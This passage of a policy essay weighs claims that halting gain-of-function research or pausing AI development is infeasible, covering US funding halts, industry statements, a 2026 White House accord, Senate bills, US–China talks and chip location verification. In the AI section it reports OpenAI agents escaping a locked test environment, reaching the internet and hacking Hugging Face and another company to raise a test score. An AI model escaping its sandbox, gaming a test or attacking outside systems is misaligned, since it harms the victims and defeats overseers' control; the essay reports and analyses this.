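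NIH could argue that if officials suspect some projects on a list are dangerous, it is cautious to stop all of them while they check, and that this does little harm if the check is quick. But this check was slow, and the 120 days ran out in early September 2025 with no new policy. Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the policy and wanted strict limits, called the delay very disappointing. Opponents of the halt thought it had stopped too much research, and some supporters thought it should have gone further.

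### The 2026 ban

The replacement policy, United States Government (2026), *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and expands the definition to include work with "a substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes. The ban covers creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

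A new independent panel must review a second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, before an agency can fund it. The policy's definition of "potential" shows how hard the drafting is. Experts in the field must generally expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood", and an outcome that is possible but highly unlikely does not count. The policy gives no figure for either phrase, so one expert might regard a 2% chance as non-trivial and another as highly unlikely.

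Researchers have a strong reason to be cautious. They must state in writing whether their project falls into either category, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Anyone who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose their current funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. An unnecessary report only causes delay, though the panel alone may take 90 days. Some researchers will probably report harmless projects or choose a different subject.

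Lipsitch, who had given the 2024 rules an A minus, was less sure about the new ones. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that officials could apply them in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall's view had changed more, and she now thought the government meant to discourage infectious disease research.

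In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH told researchers that suspended projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. The government's policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, so the deadline was either 17 November 2026 or will be in mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes with entries up to 16 November, still advises institutions to watch for the guidance, and none appears to have been issued by early December. A project suspended in June 2025 has therefore been on hold for almost 18 months.

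### Research abroad and private money

Virologists who oppose American halts often argue that the work will move to countries with weaker safety rules. Suppose that a share *f* of the halted work moves abroad, and that the laboratories there are *k* times as likely to have a serious accident. The risk that remains, as a fraction of the original, is then

*f* × *k*.

If a fifth of the work moves to laboratories that are three times as dangerous, 60% of the original risk remains. If half of it moves, the risk rises to 150% of the original level. A halt can therefore reduce risk even if some work relocates, and the critics need to show that *f* × *k*, the share of work that moves multiplied by the relative danger of the new laboratories, is greater than one.

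Nobody has good figures for either number. Foreign laboratories can do this research, and Dutch scientists did some of the work that started the controversy. In 2013 a team in Harbin, China, published influenza experiments that several Western scientists condemned as reckless, but the American funding pause began more than a year later, so it cannot have driven that work to China. Scientists also cannot easily move a specialised laboratory and its staff for one project. The American government has some influence over work abroad because it funds part of it, and in 2025 NIH cut off funding for foreign projects. It is not known whether those laboratories found other money.

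The argument about private funding is stronger, because federal officials accept it. Under the 2014 pause, officials could only ask privately funded scientists to cooperate. Trump's order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal funding, including proposals for any new law they needed. According to the 2026 policy, an interagency group will "explore" the matter, and ending all such research in the United States will take further legislation.

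Federal oversight extends to some privately funded research. Any institution that receives federal life sciences money must now check all its research in the field, whoever funds it, and report relevant privately funded projects every year. This requirement covers most large universities, but not companies and private institutes that take no such money. The government can only "strongly encourage" them to follow similar procedures.

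A law could cover privately funded laboratories. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Federal Select Agent Program already regulates who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous microbes and toxins, including at those laboratories. Congress would have to extend that kind of control from possessing a listed microbe to altering one, which again raises the problem of defining which alterations to cover. One bill the Service mentions, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a board to review high-risk proposals, but only those seeking federal money.

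### Did anyone become safer?

The case for a halt depends on how bad an accident could be. A pandemic caused by an experiment could kill people who were never asked about the work and would never benefit from it. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated that each year of work on a dangerous, transmissible influenza virus in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Supporters of a halt also argue that scientists can learn much of what they need from safer experiments. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), director Jay Bhattacharya presents the ban as keeping his promise of strong and transparent oversight.

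Fouchier rejected the 2014 estimate, arguing that it ignored the precautions in laboratories like his. He calculated that such an accident would be expected less than once in billions of years. Critics of the halts add that viruses evolve whether or not anyone studies them, so a country that stops research may be less prepared for the next natural outbreak. The American Society for Microbiology also warns in ASM (2026) that stopping several broadly defined kinds of research would weaken the country's response to infectious disease. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness.

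The two estimates imply very different benefits from the 2014 pause. Eleven projects stayed on hold for about three years, or 33 project-years. If each had been as dangerous as the work Lipsitch and Inglesby had in mind, the pause would have avoided a 0.3% to 3% chance of a pandemic, a large benefit for delaying so few projects. That range is probably too high, because not all the projects were that dangerous and some of the influenza work went ahead later anyway. Fouchier's figures imply almost no benefit. Experience cannot show which estimate is right, because even on the highest estimate there was a 97% chance that those projects would have caused no pandemic in three years.

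The drawbacks are easier to see, though nobody has measured them well either. ASM (2025), a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, said that the suspensions under Trump's order had hampered work on treatments and diagnostics. The organisations have an interest in the matter because they represent scientists who lost funding, but NIH does not dispute that it stopped the grants. It is much less certain what the stopped projects would have discovered.

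In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, welcomed some of the 2025 order's protections against misuse but thought the order also threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics. Several experts quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health likewise feared that vague wording would stop low-risk studies with large benefits, while Lipsitch gave the order cautious support.

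### Verdicts

Any claim that a moratorium could not be imposed at all is **overturned**. Influenza researchers observed a voluntary moratorium for a year, and the US government twice stopped projects by withholding funding.

The evidence is mixed on the claim that nobody can define gain-of-function research. A definition limited to one virus and one property worked in 2012. A broader definition used in 2014 covered ten projects that NIH later exempted, and a still broader one used in 2025 led officials to suspend tuberculosis research that their own reviewers thought safe.

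The claim that research will move abroad also has a **mixed** record. In 2013, some work could resume in other countries while American laboratories waited, but there is no good evidence that a halt has caused research to relocate, let alone that relocation has cancelled out the halt's benefit.

The claim that privately funded work will escape a moratorium is correct if the moratorium is enforced only through federal grants. Congress has not passed a law to stop such work, so it is untested whether one could.

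The claim that halts will stop useful research is **borne out** for the 2014 and 2025 halts, although exemptions limited the damage in 2014. How much that damage set back vaccines or treatments is unknown.

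## Calls to pause or slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

The US government could halt gain-of-function research at universities because it funded the research. Private companies pay for most work on advanced AI, so people who want to stop or slow that work have had to persuade the companies, Congress, or the governments of the United States and China. Critics have called each of these approaches unrealistic. By early December 2026, two leading companies had delayed some of their models and six had signed a joint safety pledge, but no government had limited how fast its own companies could develop AI.

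### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and they asked governments to impose one if the developers did not agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

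Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI teams at Google and Baidu, replied that only government intervention could realistically stop every team from building larger models, and he thought that would be bad policy. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wondered who would stop and whether every country would agree to stop. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that a pause would simply benefit China. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

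Ng and Gates predicted refusal, with some justification. No laboratory announced a pause, and Musk founded an AI company that year. But a pause at the level of GPT-4 did not need every team in the world to take part, because only a few companies, most of them American, could then afford to train anything larger. No government tried to bring those companies together, so the claim that a six-month pause was unworkable is untested.

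Dario Amodei of Anthropic had a different objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) writes that pausing "made little sense" in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His objection is that a pause would have been of little use, which would apply even if every laboratory had been willing to stop. But he overlooks work that did not depend on better models. Governments could have used the six months to start on rules and inspection methods, which were still missing three years later.

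### What Amodei and others said in 2025 and 2026

Amodei's own statements are the fullest record of one person's view of a pause:

| Date | What he said | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Pausing AI is "just not possible" | Rival countries would carry on, and investors would resist |
| January 2026 | Stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable | Other companies and authoritarian states would carry on, and nobody could enforce a halt |
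| September 2026 | Developers must slow down, though a full pause would be the hardest thing to agree on | AI is speeding up its own development, and AI agents have attacked outside companies |
| November 2026 | A pause is infeasible and undesirable, but developers must slow down | Authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI brings great benefits, and it can be built safely |

In 2025 he emphasized financial pressure, saying that if he proposed even a slight restriction, many trillions of dollars of capital were lined up against him. In the January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. He thought a slight slowdown was possible if the United States denied advanced chips to its rivals and used some of its lead to proceed more cautiously. Anthropic has used similar reasoning to explain why it exists.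 In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its work a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, companies focused on safety should be among the leaders.

Anthropic had earlier treated a halt as possible. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, it wrote that if making AI safe proved close to impossible, it might try to direct the world's efforts towards halting AI progress, a plan that makes sense only if a halt can be achieved.

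Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has long challenged the assumption that a valuable technology is bound to arrive on schedule. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she complained that people dismissed a slowdown without analysing it, and she listed technologies that societies had held back despite their value, including human cloning and some vaccines. She challenged the assumption again in April 2026. Her examples show that societies sometimes hold back technologies that promise a profit, but few of those technologies also promised a military advantage, which is the main reason to expect governments to race for AI.

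Over the next few months the companies themselves began to ask for ways to slow down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

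That month 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

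This claim of infeasibility rests on missing tools, so it would stop being true once somebody built them. The signatories used it as a reason to start work. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a related case for "building the brakes", which means giving the world the option to hold AI back in case stronger evidence of danger appears. The essay treats the feasibility and the desirability of particular restraints as separate questions. Somebody could therefore support Anthropic's pause mechanism and oppose a pause today.

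By September the heads of several competing companies had publicly agreed that development should slow down. Altman said that pacing AI did not mean stopping it, and that progress would remain rapid "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", as Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Musk also supported a slowdown. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company would support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

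Amodei gives two reasons for changing his position in September. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

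Both reasons concern how dangerous AI is, so they bear on whether a slowdown is desirable, but neither explains why Chinese developers or American investors, whom he named as obstacles in 2025, would now accept one. Fear may have made them more willing, but he does not base his case on that. His view of what is possible may also have changed less than it seems. In January he allowed for a slight slowdown, and in September he wrote that under his plan progress "will still seem fast".

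Altman's change of view looks similar. He said the Hugging Face breach was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and soon afterwards said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to protect itself. He did not say he had found a new way to make competitors cooperate.

### The argument from competition

Most of the people who call a slowdown unrealistic rely on some version of the same argument. Set out in full, it has five steps:

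1. The leading American companies are close together, so a company that slows down alone soon falls behind.
2. A company that falls behind loses customers and investors, and it needs their money to build its next model.
3. The companies would therefore have to slow down together, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and one of them may refuse.
4. If all the American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would carry on and overtake them.
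5. A deal with China would need a way to check compliance. Without one, each government would expect the other to cheat.

The conclusion is that nobody slows down, even if slowing down together would make everyone safer. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, a workable agreement would leave everyone better off.

The argument depends on how large the leads are. In November Amodei put the usual gap between the leading American companies at a few months or less, and their usual lead over Chinese developers at no more than six to 12 months. A six-week halt by all the American companies would use up 23% of a six-month lead, or 12% of a 12-month lead. Working at half speed for a year would shrink the lead by six months if Chinese developers kept moving at the old American speed, eliminating a six-month lead and halving a 12-month one.

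On these figures, American companies could therefore keep their lead over China through a small delay, but not a large one. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down would allow "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. A delay that long would lose the lead unless China also slowed down or fell further behind. This is why his plan combines talks with China and continued export controls on chips.

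The figures are also based on the assumption that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. But Chinese developers have trained their models partly on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. If American companies released less capable models, or released models later, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and might also slow down, though it is unclear by how much.

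The second step, about investors, is plausible given the sums involved. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. But investors do not always punish caution. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed a model. The price may have risen for other reasons, and investors might react differently to a year-long delay. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggests judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether they avoid crashes. If customers did that, a careful company would lose less business by slowing down.

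The argument also assumes that coming first is better. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, called the competition "a deadly race" that people must slow to survive. The first company to build superhuman AI does not benefit from winning if it cannot control what it built. Companies keep racing partly because each thinks it would handle the technology more safely than its rivals.

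A reader's comment on the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrates this belief with hypothetical numbers. In the example, AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds it first and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If the careful company stops alone, it gives up its chance of building AI first, which leaves a 60% chance of a good outcome.

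A short delay is a different calculation. Suppose the careful company has a 60% chance of finishing first. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 60% = 72%.

A delay that reduces the company's chance of finishing first to 55% leaves the overall chance at 72% if it also raises the company's own odds from 80% to about 82%. Any larger improvement makes the delay worthwhile. The commenter's reasoning can therefore justify refusing to stop alone, but not refusing every delay. It also relies on the company's opinion of its own carefulness, and rival companies may each think they are the careful one.

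### One company slowing alone

Altman said that OpenAI paused training of its own models after the Hugging Face breach. In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and it remained among the leading developers despite giving up the October release.

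Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the company needed at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned and that a thief could copy. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

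Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period, which Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic trained four such models in a year, the waits would total 56 days, but its researchers could presumably keep using older models in the meantime.

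These delays are small compared with the recent acceleration. ABC News reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A delay in pretraining leaves staff free to do other research, so Anthropic did not lose all six weeks of work. Even if it had, the other 46 weeks of the year would have produced about as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier speed.

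Another LessWrong commenter asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining several models and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. A third commenter replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake delay. Embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same access as employees, could offer better evidence. In September Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators and has since begun working with them.

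Soon after that promise, Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too. Amodei has long argued for such a "race to the top," in which one company adopts a safety practice, job candidates and customers notice, and its competitors copy it. But evaluators take up little of a company's time, so we cannot tell from OpenAI's response whether it would copy a long delay.

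The claim that no company can feasibly slow down alone is **overturned** for delays of several weeks, but **untested** for delays long enough to make a company lose its place among the leaders.

### American companies together

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies building the most advanced models should set up:

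- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all the others.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements and carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

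The signatories disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu also notes that the *New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, managers can fail to act on a problem that an internal team has found. The outside auditor and the board committee could help, but a company could legally ignore them too.

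None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so Zuckerberg could sign the accord while opposing a coordinated slowdown. A limit on speed would be harder to agree on because the companies would have to give something up, and Meta could gain by staying out while the others held back.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, though nobody knows how serious it is. Amodei thinks that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, and he has suggested antitrust waivers. Altman said that OpenAI did not need an exemption before working on safety. They may both be right, because sharing methods for testing models carries less legal risk than agreeing to hold back products. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to the waiver on principle, arguing that a few powerful companies in one country should not write the rules "behind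 an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with Amodei's and Altman's companies, but his point holds regardless, since an agreement to slow down could also protect the companies that are already ahead.

Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, warned before the signing that independent audits would remain voluntary and company-controlled until companies made firm commitments public. The accord makes a promise public but lets each company choose its own auditor.

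The claim that fierce competitors cannot agree on anything about safety is **overturned**. Whether they could agree to slow down together and keep that agreement is **untested**.

### A law

A law would avoid much of the difficulty the companies face, because it would bind Meta along with the rest and would not depend on trust between competitors. Anthropic began asking for stronger federal rules in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that state laws requiring developers to publish their safety practices are no longer sufficient. In an essay of the same name, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. His concern is that Congress might be able to pass a law, but too late for it to be useful.

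By mid-September, senators had put forward at least three proposals: a "kill switch" for AI from John Kennedy, a safety bill from Josh Hawley, and a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) from Bernie Sanders. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect any of the proposals to advance.

Events soon supported that forecast. The Senate refused Kennedy's request to advance his bill by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). By 29 September, talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). A Republican then blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat, although two of Warner's other bills passed (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing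 AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

These defeats are weaker evidence than they look, because under unanimous consent a single senator can stop a bill that the other 99 support. The method is a quick way to pass uncontroversial bills, and a failed attempt does not show how many senators would vote for a limit on AI. The division was also not simply between parties, since Kennedy and Hawley are Republicans.

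The government has also shown that it can restrict an AI company under existing law. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. This did not stop Anthropic from developing new models, but mainly because officials have not decided to use such powers to slow development. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests other methods that would not need foreign consent, such as making companies more responsible for the risks of their technology and limiting data centres' access to electricity and water.

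In November Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Pacing would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift after the midterm elections.

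The prediction that the Senate would not act on AI bills that autumn was **borne out**. The broader claim that Congress cannot pass a binding limit is **untested**, because supporters have not yet brought one to an ordinary vote.

### Washington and Beijing

Many critics consider China the decisive obstacle. Wachter told the Associated Press that a slowdown was possible in theory, but that the cooperation it needed between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" given the current state of the world. Amodei divides the problem into four possible agreements, which Huamani and Chan list from the easiest to the hardest:

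1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. Tests for dangerous abilities before companies release a model, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. A speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.
4. A substantial limit on the overall pace of AI development, or even a pause.

This ranking helps explain why Amodei calls a pause infeasible but supports a slowdown, even though a slowdown also needs rivals to hold back. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. A government that gives up little by complying has little to gain from breaking the agreement. He compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep enough to deter an attack.

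The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can measure the speed of research. A complete halt would be a simpler rule to state than "only somewhat fast", and so perhaps simpler to check, even if it is harder to agree on.

So far, the two governments have agreed on a communication channel for incidents involving AI, which is easier than any of the four. The White House announced the "bilateral communication channel" when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Beijing did not comment immediately, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents also agreed to use the term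 "super intelligence".

A hotline lets one government warn another about an accident. It does not restrict anyone's research, so there is little to cheat on and no need for inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, a few weeks before they agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty. That sequence is encouraging, but they had already negotiated over nuclear tests for five years, and the United States and China have held no comparable talks about AI.

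The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2 October 2026) reports that Trump turned down joint safety work with China despite the progress at the summit. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Xi said during his visit that AI must develop under human control, but that statement doesn't commit China to anything.

If Trump means what he says, the situation may be a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because his government would rather race than have both countries hold back. Better inspections would not change that preference, but a serious accident or a president who took the danger more seriously might. Trump could also be bargaining, and governments have reversed firmer refusals than this one, as Moscow did over the zero option.

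The claim that the United States and China cannot agree on anything about AI safety is **overturned**, though the agreement that overturned it requires very little of either country. The claim that they could not agree to limit AI development is **untested**. So far, the clearest public refusal has come from the US government.

### A full halt

Amodei's November claim that a pause is infeasible is untested, because nobody with the power to stop AI development worldwide has tried to. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence has not advanced, and the United States and China have not opened negotiations on a halt.

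He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He evidently thinks a company can stop by itself, so the halt he considers infeasible must be one that includes its competitors. The people who would have to agree to such a halt include Zuckerberg, who opposes even a coordinated slowdown, and Trump, who does not accept that the danger is serious. Their first objection is that they do not want a halt, and neither has had to find out whether one could work.

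## Whether limits on AI development can be verified

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want to know whether the other was complying. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but nobody can detect AI training that way. A verifier would have to find out where the advanced chips are, what their owners use them for, and what happens inside AI companies.

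Most proposals for verifying limits start with chips, because developers need thousands of them to train a leading model and only a few firms can make them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs use buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, and that the number of operations used in training gives a rough measure of what a model can do. Governments have made little use of these facts so far. The European Union imposes extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it relies on the developers' own figures.

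### Where the chips are

The low-tech method is a chip registry backed by inspections. Governments would declare their chips, and inspectors would count the chips in data centres and install cameras so that nobody could remove any unseen. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspections could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Inspectors would miss undeclared chips, so somebody would also have to monitor chip factories and stop smuggling. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips this way more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because developers can spread one training run across many sites.

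The other method is to check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, or "ping", and the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, since a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. To make a chip seem nearer than it is, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and use it in another machine close to the server. Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem farther away. A slow reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved the chip, since the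 network may be busy.

### The claim that chips could not be tracked

Location checks are the best test so far of a feasibility claim about verifying AI. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to include a way to verify exported chips' locations. Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources said that Google's parent company, Alphabet, already used something similar to track its own AI chips.

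Two weeks after the House bill appeared, Hoefer (2025) called real-time tracking "simply not feasible at scale" in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, argued that it would take vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation, and that neither existed. He said that owners could disable the pings or route them through other networks. He also pointed out that location would not show whether a chip in Singapore was working for an American company or for an intermediary with ties to China.

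These objections differ in strength. Rerouting a ping adds delay, which makes a chip look farther away and more suspicious. Disabling the pings would work better, because a chip that doesn't respond could be anywhere, but the lack of response would give investigators a reason to visit. The objection about Singapore is correct, but it concerns how useful a chip's location is, not whether anyone can determine it.

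The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had already concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that software-only checks looked feasible and relatively cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the update to the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. The institute also expected the system to need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and thought the work could take as little as six months. Researchers had demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. A software check does not need a major change to a chip's design, which critics of the bill's 180-day deadline said takes two or three years.

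In July 2025, CCIA and other technology trade associations asked Congress to have experts evaluate the methods before imposing any requirements. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" first. Meeting that condition would require deploying the technology.

That December, Nvidia confirmed that it had built location software that customers could choose to install, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Three months later, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, still objected to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). The statement doesn't quite contradict Nvidia's announcement, because software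 built for willing customers might fail against a smuggler who controls the machine. The claim is also hard to disprove, because a measure that works could still have been "potentially infeasible" beforehand.

Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had been less doubtful in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which he recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The company's main worry may have been commercial. Transformer reports that Nvidia feared losing foreign customers' trust, and the Chinese authorities had already questioned the security of its chips.

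On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tool, now named Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any such diversion.

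On the day of the hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee chairman, signalled for the first time that he supported adding the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not passed the package by 4 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law.

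The act may require less than its opponents feared. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require some method of detecting diverted chips, such as pings or periodic inspections. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, sensibly argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners who know the date can move the evidence. The act would also require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, so the department could not demand an impossible one.

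The claim that the technology for location checks did not exist is **overturned**. Hoefer's claim that tracking is infeasible at scale is **mixed**. Nvidia's tool covers many chips, but these are a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold, and their owners cooperate. Whether the checks would catch determined smugglers is **untested**. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects a system of pings and follow-up inspections to produce useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also warns that significant shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention.

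A treaty would need more than this, because Nvidia's software cannot locate chips made by Huawei. Chinese manufacturers would have to adopt a similar system, and China has so far seen American chip controls as hostile. When senators moved to add the three bills to the defence package in July, Beijing called the bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

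### What the chips are doing

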